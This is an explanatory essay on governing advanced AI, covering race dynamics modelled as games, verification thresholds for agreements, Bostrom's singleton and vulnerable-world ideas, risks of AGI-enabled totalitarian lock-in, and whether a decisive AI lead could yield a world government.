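# Governing advanced AI by a singleton or a verified coalition, and whether AI advice could help rivals coordinate

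## Why rivals race when both would prefer restraint

Governments and companies might use rules, institutions and agreements to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI), deciding how fast to develop very capable systems and what limits to accept on them. Rivalry is a large part of what makes this hard. The United States and China compete over AI, as do a small number of companies, and a competitor who would happily slow down with everyone else can still have a good reason not to slow down alone.

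*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" for systems that perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that. "Advanced AI" loosely covers both. Its main physical input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. For at least a decade, developers have steadily improved their systems by using more data and compute. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that could follow if AI systems did AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work coding agents do for AI developers. Researchers disagree about how far it would go. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts,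 more than half gave at least even odds that, once AI outperformed people at most tasks, technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much.

A lead in such a technology could shift power from one state to another. Some analysts worry that a superintelligent system could cancel an adversary's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a leak-proof missile defence. That would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Companies have a similar worry, that a competitor whose systems speed up its research could pull away from them. Katzke and Futerman (2025) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that the company or project leader in control of a superintelligence would have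 a decisive advantage over the rest of its own country.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, and others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. But a government could still choose to race without being sure that a lead would be decisive or that its rival is racing. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider Chinese dominance at least as bad as loss of control, building it seems safer to them, even though it puts everyone's survival at risk.

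### The race as a game

In a simple game that models this problem, two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, and neither can see the other's choice in time to react. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both sides show restraint, each gets 3, because both enjoy the ordinary benefits of AI and can take their time over safety. If only one side races, it gets 4 because it gains supremacy, and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because neither is reliably ahead and both run the risks of haste.

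If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way (game theorists say that it dominates), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Leaders on both sides can understand it and sincerely tell each other that they would prefer to slow down, but they will still race, because a promise alone doesn't change any of the numbers in the table. That may be why leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, in the July 2026 appeal described in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

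These tools are mostly for verification, which is how one party to an agreement determines whether another is keeping it. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify compliance. They have to guard against breakout, a party's secret or sudden advance past an agreed limit.

Suppose that A and B agree to restrain themselves, that A then cheats, and that B catches the cheat in time with probability *p*. "In time" means before the breakout becomes decisive, so that B can restart its own programme and both are back to racing at 1 each. With probability 1 − *p*, B notices too late or never, and A collects its 4. Cheating is then worth

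4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*

against 3 for keeping the agreement. Restraint holds when 3 ≥ 4 − 3*p*, which is to say when *p* is at least one third.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is lower than one might expect. A cheat who gets away with it gains 1 (from 3 to 4), and one who is caught loses 2 (from 3 to 1), so a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to remove the expected gain. But this threshold depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured. It equals (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from racing alone, R the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff from mutual racing. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, B would have to catch seven cheats out of nine. Anyone who believes that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage is, in effect, assuming that T is very large. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the same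 point without a formula in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where he argued that cooperation is more likely when exploiting others brings little, mutual cooperation brings a lot, and mutual non-cooperation is costly.

The game leaves out the money and effort that monitoring takes. If monitoring lowered each side's payoff by more than 2, both would be better off with the race. Secrecy is probably the more serious difficulty. Inspectors who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden system may also learn other things. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who hold that the main obstacle to arms control in general is that a state must reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers its security. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals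 Cooperate?* that even joint research on AI safety can leak sensitive information or help a rival catch up. Katzke and Futerman are fairly hopeful about superintelligence in particular, since they expect its developers to need the largest data centres, which a state could keep separate from its military computing. They concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could undo this advantage.

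The assumption that a caught cheat goes back to 1 is also optimistic, because the cheat may keep a head start. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the stability of an agreement between two blocs depends on how much the first defector improves its odds in the race that follows. If monitoring is close to real time, a breakout would have to succeed extremely quickly, perhaps within hours.

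In practice, there are more than two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, as the table above does, because so few places have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. That is a fair simplification for now, but full compliance becomes less likely as the number of parties grows. If an agreement needed five other parties to comply, and each independently had a 90% chance of doing so, all five would comply only 59% of the time. The paper also lets one state be ahead of the other, and in some cases the leader then prefers to pause while the laggard races to overtake it. The symmetric table can't produce that result. It also leaves out changes over time, but compute can grow during a pause, which is the subject of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

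### Information problems and commitment problems

War is the classic case of rivals doing something both would rather avoid, and the best-known explanation for it carries over to AI. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because war is destructive, there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. If two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them $20, then fighting is worth $30 to each. Both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational leaders still fight, apart from disputes over things that can't be divided, which he thought rare.

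One is an information problem, in which rivals miss a deal because they hold different beliefs and have reasons to misstate what they know. If both states in the example are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Fearon illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and that Japan would not dare to attack, so they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. His estimate was better grounded because Japan had superior intelligence on Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Japan could not just tell the Russians this. They would have had no reason to believe a claim that a weak state would also make, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made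 the plan less likely to work.

The other is a commitment problem, in which rivals miss a deal because at least one would later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. A destructive war followed that both sides had clearly wished to avoid, and Fearon cautiously suggests that Stalin's inability to make a binding promise contributed to it. Better intelligence about the Soviet army would not have removed the Finns' worry about what Stalin could do once he had the islands.

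A shift in power creates the same trouble even if nobody hands over any territory. Let *w*₁ be a rising state's chance of winning a war today and *w*₂ its higher chance tomorrow. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to this one, and *c* the declining state's cost of fighting. In Fearon's model the declining state does better to attack at once whenever

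δ*w*₂ − *w*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

Under that condition, the rising state could concede everything in dispute today and still not prevent the war, because it cannot credibly promise to keep its demands modest once it is strong. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion.

Both problems look serious for AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's scheme, says that satellites can show roughly how much data centre capacity a rival has, but not which algorithms it runs there or how capable the resulting systems are. The essay considers the commitment problem worse, because a state that gained a decisive strategic advantage could break any treaty it had already signed, and by definition nobody could punish it. It estimates a better than even chance that a country that developed superintelligence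 on its own would gain such an advantage. This is one author's guess, but the argument holds as long as the chance is large enough to frighten the other side.

It also limits what verification can do. Inspectors can expose a broken promise, but that helps only if the other parties can still respond. Repeated dealings usually give rivals a reason to behave well, but they don't help much here either. Fearon compares states that fear a surprise attack to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. However long they expect to live side by side, neither can safely trust first and retaliate later. A gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other would be dead before he could retaliate, so they need a sheriff to enforce the peace.

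### When neither side wants to cheat

The prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic a model. In an assurance game, each side prefers to restrain itself if the other does, but to race if the other races. Neither is tempted to exploit the other's restraint, so if they race, it is because they fear the other won't hold back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

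Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a game of this sort. If superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage, they reason, then trying to build it invites a pre-emptive attack, and losing control of it would put its makers in mortal danger. So even a state that races alone does worse than if both had held back. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their own description.) With those numbers, a state should hold back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

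In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing is the only stable outcome when two states are nearly level and consider a rival's lead worse than the risk of catastrophe. As they come to rate that risk higher, they face an assurance game instead. Fearon doubted that two states would have much trouble with a pure assurance game, since they could simply talk. If he is right, the remaining difficulty is that each side may be unsure which game the other thinks it is playing, which is again an information problem.

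Verification changes the original game in the same way. Once *p* passes one third, restraint is the best reply to restraint, but racing is still the best reply to a rival who is secretly racing. The better the monitoring, the less trust each side needs. If each side has a 50% chance of catching the other in time, A should comply only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to comply. If the chance of detection is 80%, 12.5% is enough. At exactly one third, A would have to be certain that B would comply, so one third is the bare minimum.

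There are two broad answers to this problem. One is a single authority over the rivals, which in its full form is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The other is a verified coalition, in which states and firms make a binding agreement, can check one another's compliance, and are prepared to respond to a breach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and track AI chips. Some hope to manage without either. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) allow that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security.

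AI itself might help rivals coordinate. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that advanced systems could supply information, help monitor arms control and reduce the misperceptions that lead to conflict. Leaders who took advice from such systems about what is likely true and what would follow from each option might more easily see a deal that both sides prefer. This could help with the information problem, but it is much less clear what an adviser could do about a promise that one side will later be strong enough to break, or why a government would believe an adviser that its rival had built.

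## What a singleton is, and the case for and against one

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from mathematics, where a singleton is a set with only one member. He used it for a world order with a single agency at the top. That agency can at least prevent any threat to its existence or supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

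A singleton's domain has to include everyone close enough to interfere. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Several singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, if nobody else were powerful enough to threaten the machine or thwart its plans. He also includes two cases that need no government. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as a single agency. In the other, a moral code spreads because it requires its followers to favour each other. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, outsiders gain by joining,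 and eventually everyone joins. The code would also have to be detailed enough to coordinate people's actions worldwide.

World government is therefore only one kind of singleton. All kinds can solve global coordination problems, such as the race in which both sides would prefer restraint. An entry on singletons that a user named Pablo created on the Effective Altruism Forum uses a looser definition, requiring only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. A singleton could still contain millions of people with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and they could even choose its policies by vote. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and meddlesome because large human bureaucracies often are.

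### Five hard cases

The definition is easier to understand when applied to cases near its edge.

| | Single agency at the top? | Can prevent threats to its supremacy? | Controls major features of its domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945–1949 | No | No | No |
| UN Security Council | On paper, for peace and security | No | No |
| Universal treaty without enforcement | No | No | No |
| Two powers that rule jointly | Only if their joint decisions bind both | Only if neither could break away | Yes, while they agree |
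| Hidden enforcer that only keeps the peace | Yes | Yes | Depends on what else it could do |

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it could not keep its lead. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build a bomb, though Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Arguably, the United States could have stopped the Soviet programme by force and chose not to. That matters because the definition of a singleton depends on what an agency can do, whether or not it does it. But the American government would still fail the second condition, because it had no power to tax the Soviet economy or redraw Soviet borders.

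The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise sanctions or the use of force. But each of its five permanent members has a veto, and the Council has no army of its own, so it cannot act against the states most able to defy it. It also cannot levy taxes. Bostrom counts the United Nations and the League of Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government.

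If every state signed and complied with an unenforceable treaty to limit AI, nobody could stop a signatory from leaving later. The self-enforcing moral code is different because its followers can monitor one another and put those who stay outside at a disadvantage. A treaty on a single subject would also leave most features of the world outside its control.

Joint rule by two powers is harder to classify. A committee of two can be a single agency if it has a way to settle disagreements and neither member can ignore the result. If each power keeps its own army and could leave, the pair cannot prevent the threat each poses to their joint rule, so they are an alliance instead. A verified coalition is not a single agency either, because its members remain independent.

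The hidden enforcer is Bostrom's own example. He imagines a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice in daily life and that guarantees only security or a few other background conditions. If the machine could set taxes and move borders but doesn't, it meets both parts of his definition. If it could only disable weapons, it could end an arms race but would, strictly speaking, fail the second part. The definition is therefore a little too demanding for his example. This matters because a good part of the case for a singleton supports only one with such limited powers.

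### What a singleton could solve

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. The reason to want a good one is that some coordination problems may be impossible to solve in a world with many independent agencies at the top.

Arms races are the clearest example. In the game between two rivals, racing always paid 1 more than restraint. An authority above both, which Fearon's gunslingers lacked, could reverse this by imposing a penalty larger than 1 on anyone who races. Restraint would then be better whatever the rival did, so neither side would have to trust the other, as they still must with verification alone. If the authority catches only one racer in three, a penalty larger than 3 has the same effect on average. Bostrom points out that even a race that never ends in war uses up a great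 deal of money and effort.

He also worries about a race to colonise space. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, colonists without a singleton burn up the resources that all of them could have shared. This is a remote concern for AI governance today, but it has the same structure as an arms race, because a colonist who holds back leaves more for the others to take.

Bostrom's third example is extreme inequality. One state, or a small group, might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. He admits that this group might itself become a singleton. So the comparison is between a singleton people create beforehand, with some agreement on sharing the benefits, and one the winner of a race imposes afterwards. The argument is strong for readers who already expect a winner to take everything but weak for those who expect power to stay divided.

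The last problem is evolution, in the broad sense that whatever survives and spreads best becomes more common. Bostrom sees no firm reason to think this will always favour things people value. For instance, if employers could copy digital workers, they might make the most copies of those willing to give up everything except work. A singleton could change which traits help a worker or an organisation to spread. A single company or state couldn't do this for long, because it would fall behind competitors that didn't.

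### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper gives a more specific reason for strong global governance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it and could not be uninvented.

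An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make one. Secrecy would have failed eventually, because any able physics student could have worked out the method. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from its territory. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened.

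Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology continues to develop, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

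The default condition has three features. States cannot monitor people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely, with many people and states acting largely out of self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly as a result.

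Easy nuclear weapons would be dangerous because of those few. Other black balls would be dangerous because of ordinary self-interest. A weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first could tempt a cautious government to strike, and a far worse form of global warming could result from millions of people each doing a little harm. Bostrom thinks a race to superintelligence could put its leaders under pressure similar to that created by the first-strike weapon. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more willing to take risks.

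He considers four ways to escape. Halting technology everywhere is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe in itself, though avoiding particular lines of research can make sense. Changing people's motives might help if only a few governments mattered, but would be close to hopeless against a weapon that anyone could make. That leaves far more effective policing and far stronger global governance. For policing, he imagines that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI systems monitor for signs of an attack. If this cost about $140 per person a year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. For governance, he imagines an institution that could order any state to dismantle a weapon and carry out the inspections needed to confirm that it had.

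Domestic surveillance and global governance don't help equally with every danger. For rivalry between states, Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could just as easily make things worse, since states with tight control over their people have fought the bloodiest wars. An AI race that only a few governments and companies can enter is mostly a problem for global governance, and solving it doesn't require monitoring everyone. That would change if dangerous systems became cheap enough for anyone to build.

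All this supports something narrower than a full singleton. Bostrom wants an institution that can prevent war between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate the most dangerous technologies. It would not need to make states cooperate on much else. Powerful multilateral institutions might fill this role, or a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. An institution that could do these things against the will of any state would have most of the first power in Bostrom's definition of a singleton, but perhaps very little of the second.

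The strength of the argument depends on how likely the hypothesis is. Bostrom regards it as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says he has not weighed the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance against the benefits.

Bostrom doubts there would be time to act if governments accepted the hypothesis but waited until a dangerous technology came into view. The Cold War superpowers lived with the risk of annihilation for decades and agreed to only limited disarmament, and a new technology might give only hours or days of warning. This is a good argument against waiting, but governments would have to build the surveillance or the authority before anyone could show that it was necessary, and Bostrom concedes that merely having such a system on standby could make oppression more likely. He suggests designing it so that several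 independent parties must consent before it operates, but doesn't say how likely that is to work.

### What the world would lose without rivals

Bostrom lists several ways the rest of the world limits the damage when a state goes bad. Competitors may overtake a stagnant state or invade it. Some of its people can leave. Inventions from elsewhere eventually reach it, and its reformers can copy more successful societies. None of these checks would operate in a bad singleton, because there would be no other societies outside it.

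The loss of any refuge would hurt individuals first. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Minorities would suffer most, since leaving doesn't require winning an election or a revolution, and they are the least likely to win either. The loss of examples of other ways to live may be just as serious in the long run. In his later paper, Bostrom worries that a world government committed to a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

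Creating a singleton could be dangerous too. If one nation tried to do it by force while others still had significant power, the attempt might cause the war that a singleton is supposed to prevent.

The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that totalitarian regimes such as those in Russia, Germany and China killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to try to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers.

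The main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Caplan notes in extracts he posted on the blog Econlib (2005) that military defeat ended Hitler's rule after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asks whether totalitarian governments are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

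Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes face a dilemma over succession. To last, a regime has to produce future leaders who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it must either expose those leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. North Korea is a partial example, since one family has held power there for three generations while the country has become much poorer than South Korea. A totalitarian world government would have no rival to fall behind, and its future leaders would have no freer country to admire. So Caplan considers anything that helps with succession the great technological danger, and movement towards world government the great political one.

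In a later post on Econlib (2008), he quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He admits to a good deal of guesswork. Three regimes are also a small sample, and one of them lost a war it had started.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours is more sceptical. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that a regime would first have to dominate a substantial fraction of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Few regimes have come close to doing all this. But a world government set up for good reasons would already have removed the outside competition, and a would-be dictator would only have to capture it. Caplan similarly warns that people who look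 to world government for protection from global catastrophes could be preparing the way for something worse.

### How AI could make an institution last

Lock-in means that nobody can displace a set of rulers, values or institutions any longer. In *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel uses Bostrom's concept to define it. He considers values locked in if a singleton based on artificial general intelligence (AGI) holds them and they don't change over time.

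*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to perfectly preserve a detailed specification of a wide variety of values far into the future. It also argues that institutions built on AGI could, with high probability, competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

A comparison with a written constitution makes the first claim easier to believe. A constitution's text may survive for centuries, but the people who knew its intended meaning die, and later judges read the same words differently. If an AI system understood the founders' intentions well enough to apply them to new cases, the founders could store copies of it in many places. Error-correcting codes, which add redundant data to a file, would let the institution restore damaged copies. It could then use the same system to judge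 new cases a thousand years later.

Officials must also keep acting on the values without drifting from them. Human officials retire and are replaced by people with their own opinions, but AI officials need not age and could be replaced by exact copies. If AI officials changed as they learned on the job, other systems could regularly test them against the stored original and restart any that had drifted. This would largely remove the succession problem that Caplan thought kept totalitarian regimes short-lived.

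The institution would also have to survive its opponents. A dictator today depends on soldiers who may refuse to shoot and workers who may strike. If loyal AI systems did both kinds of work, rebels would have much less leverage. Opponents abroad would still be dangerous, because even a perfectly stable government can lose a war to a stronger neighbour. To last for millions of years, an institution would have to be a singleton or be safe from everyone outside it.

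Each of these steps could fail. Developers would need to give AI systems the values they intended, which is a large unsolved problem, and a mistake at the start could become permanent too. The tests for drift would have to keep working for far longer than any human institution has existed. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history, names lock-in as a weak point of his own case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it. Finnveden and colleagues offer a fuller argument, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years. Lock-in would be worrying over much shorter periods, though, since a bad world government that lasted five centuries because its officials never died would still be terrible.

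If lock-in technology works for a wide variety of values, founders could use it without creating a dictatorship, for example to protect free elections or a rule that lets later generations revise everything else.

### Whether internal diversity would help

Bostrom responds to the concern about losing rivals by arguing that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies and regions within itself. A superintelligent one might even increase their diversity if that helped it achieve its goals.

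This would restore several of the safeguards on his list. People could move from a badly run region to a better one, and the badly run region could still learn from its neighbours and use their inventions. Regions could compete for residents and investment. The singleton would presumably stop them from invading one another, but it could itself intervene in a disastrous region. The reply seems right about protection against local failure.

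It is much less convincing about failure of the singleton itself. A singleton can by definition suppress threats to its supremacy, so the regions would keep their freedom only as long as the singleton allowed it. A good singleton would presumably allow it, but critics fear a bad one, which could close the borders between regions and replace their governments.

A democratic world republic would be in a better position, because voters could replace a bad government while the republic itself continued. But somebody has to make the losers of an election leave office. Within a country, the courts may do it, or soldiers who refuse to obey the old government, sometimes with pressure from other countries. A world republic would have no other countries to apply that pressure. Its elections might also be worse, since the Cato Institute expects voters to know even less about a world government than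 about a national one.

A commenter on Caplan's Econlib post thought the absence of foreigners would make dictatorship harder, because a would-be world dictator would have no external enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. Dictators have used that excuse, but a catastrophic risk could also serve as one, and a singleton whose purpose was to manage such risks would always have it available.

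A more practical idea is to stop anyone from gaining full control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what should follow if the first AGI project might turn into a de facto world government. It favours a project that several democracies run together, under an interim arrangement that they must renegotiate after a set number of years. If one government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. This arrangement seems sensible, but it would protect them only while each kept enough independent power to resist the project, and until they lost that power the project would not be a singleton.

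## Whether advanced AI would bring about a singleton

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks this is more likely than not, though he calls it an open question. The hypothesis has no deadline, so a world government that appeared in ten thousand years would confirm it. Someone could therefore accept it and still doubt that advanced AI will produce a singleton in the coming decades.

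### The historical trend

Bostrom relies partly on history. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and then nation states, and there are now also multinational organisations, regional alliances and institutions of global governance. If people keep organising on ever larger scales, they should end up with one organisation for the whole world.

The trend shows that people can build institutions far larger than their ancestors would have thought possible. But its latest stages have brought more cooperation between states, whereas a singleton would need authority over them. A chiefdom that absorbed a band could tax and punish the band's members, but the World Health Organization can't tax or punish its member states. The number of states has also risen as empires broke up, from 51 UN members in 1945 to 193 today.

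The last step may also be harder than the earlier ones. Many states grew because they had to fight their neighbours, and a world government would have no neighbours. Bostrom suggests that a catastrophe could supply the pressure instead, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But both organisations left their members in control of their own armies, so neither came close to being a singleton.

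A better argument for the hypothesis, which doesn't depend on the trend, is that a singleton might only have to form once. Bostrom thinks one might be perpetually stable, whereas a world of many states could turn into a singleton in any century. If the chance were 1% per century, a singleton would more likely than not form within 69 centuries. This assumes that civilisation survives that long and that the chance doesn't fall towards zero, as it might if people spread too far into space for anyone to control them all.

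None of this is specific to AI. Bostrom lists AI, better communications and reliable lie detection among the technologies that could help a singleton to form, and mentions that cryptography could make centralised control harder. Advanced AI would lead to a singleton only through some process that turned many independent powers into one.

### A decisive lead

One way advanced AI could bring about a singleton is if the leading project got far enough ahead to dominate the world, a possibility Bostrom considers in *Superintelligence* (2014). If one machine reached strong superintelligence months before any other, it might have enough time to deal with potential competitors and establish a singleton.

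Forethought applies this to the first project to build AGI. Suppose the project can make its AGI follow instructions. The most obvious choice is to have it follow those of the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion then turned the AGI into a superintelligence, the board would control something more powerful than any government, and the project would have become a de facto world government, perhaps without anyone having planned it. Forethought presents this as a possibility worth taking seriously, in a note it describes as work in progress.

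The argument needs five premises. AI progress has to become very fast, and it has to stay fast long enough to open a large gap. Most of it has to happen inside one project. The resulting lead has to give the project power over everyone else, and the project has to use that power. If each premise were 70% likely given the ones before it, all five would hold only 17% of the time. The 70% is an illustration, but it is easy to find each premise plausible and overlook that all five must hold.

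Speed matters because the same lead gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose the amount of research a project's AI systems can do doubles every *d* months, and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind. The leader can then do 2^(*L*/*d*) times as much research as the rival.

| Research capacity doubles every | Advantage from a seven-week lead | Advantage from a seven-month lead |
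|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Three months | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| Month | 3 times | 128 times |

The leader doesn't need a sudden breakthrough to benefit from this. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues for the view in its title, against people who expect continuous growth spread over many projects. Progress in the table is also smooth, and the gap still becomes enormous if the doublings are quick enough. The table assumes that the rival stays the same number of months behind, but that lag might shrink if the rival can copy the leader.

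The evidence on the speed of AI progress is mixed. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. It also reports that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

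The acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Human researchers made both changes, so the acceleration is poor evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. If AI had since doubled the speed of research and kept it doubled, one might expect the line to bend upwards, and it hasn't. But research could be getting faster while each further point gets harder to gain, so the lack of a bend doesn't rule out a speedup.

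More direct tests give mixed results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models work on their own, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild real computer programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%. In another benchmark, models play a complex board game repeatedly, and as of July 2026 they showed little sign of learning from experience. An automated researcher would have to learn from its failed experiments, although results from one board game aren't enough to determine whether AI systems could.

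Whether fast progress would last is even less certain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step in capability requires multiplying the compute used. AI systems might find better algorithms within days, but somebody still has to make the chips and build the data centres. An intelligence explosion that ran short of compute after a few months could leave the leader only a step or two ahead.

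### How large AI leads are now

One AI company's lead over the others is usually short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for even a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. The lead can also be tiny. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, ProPakistani gave their scores as 161 and 160. At 14 points a year, that gap is less than a month of progress.

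These figures somewhat understate how long a company can lead, because a company whose new model overtakes its old one is still ahead. They also cover only publicly known models. A company could be well ahead with a system it uses internally, and an intelligence explosion would probably begin with such a system.

The gap between countries has been much steadier. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 (on data up to December 2025). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could grow to as much as nine months as China struggles with export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

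Estimates of how far China trails the US in AI vary with the test used. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap in benchmark scores fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and then to 3%. On LiveBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. But on a test suite released in October by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, a version of the same DeepSeek model scored 32 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, 60% of the new suite's weight rests on private questions or hidden answers, which are harder for developers to prepare for. This suggests that the 3% figure understates the gap, though the new suite also gives more weight to practical tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

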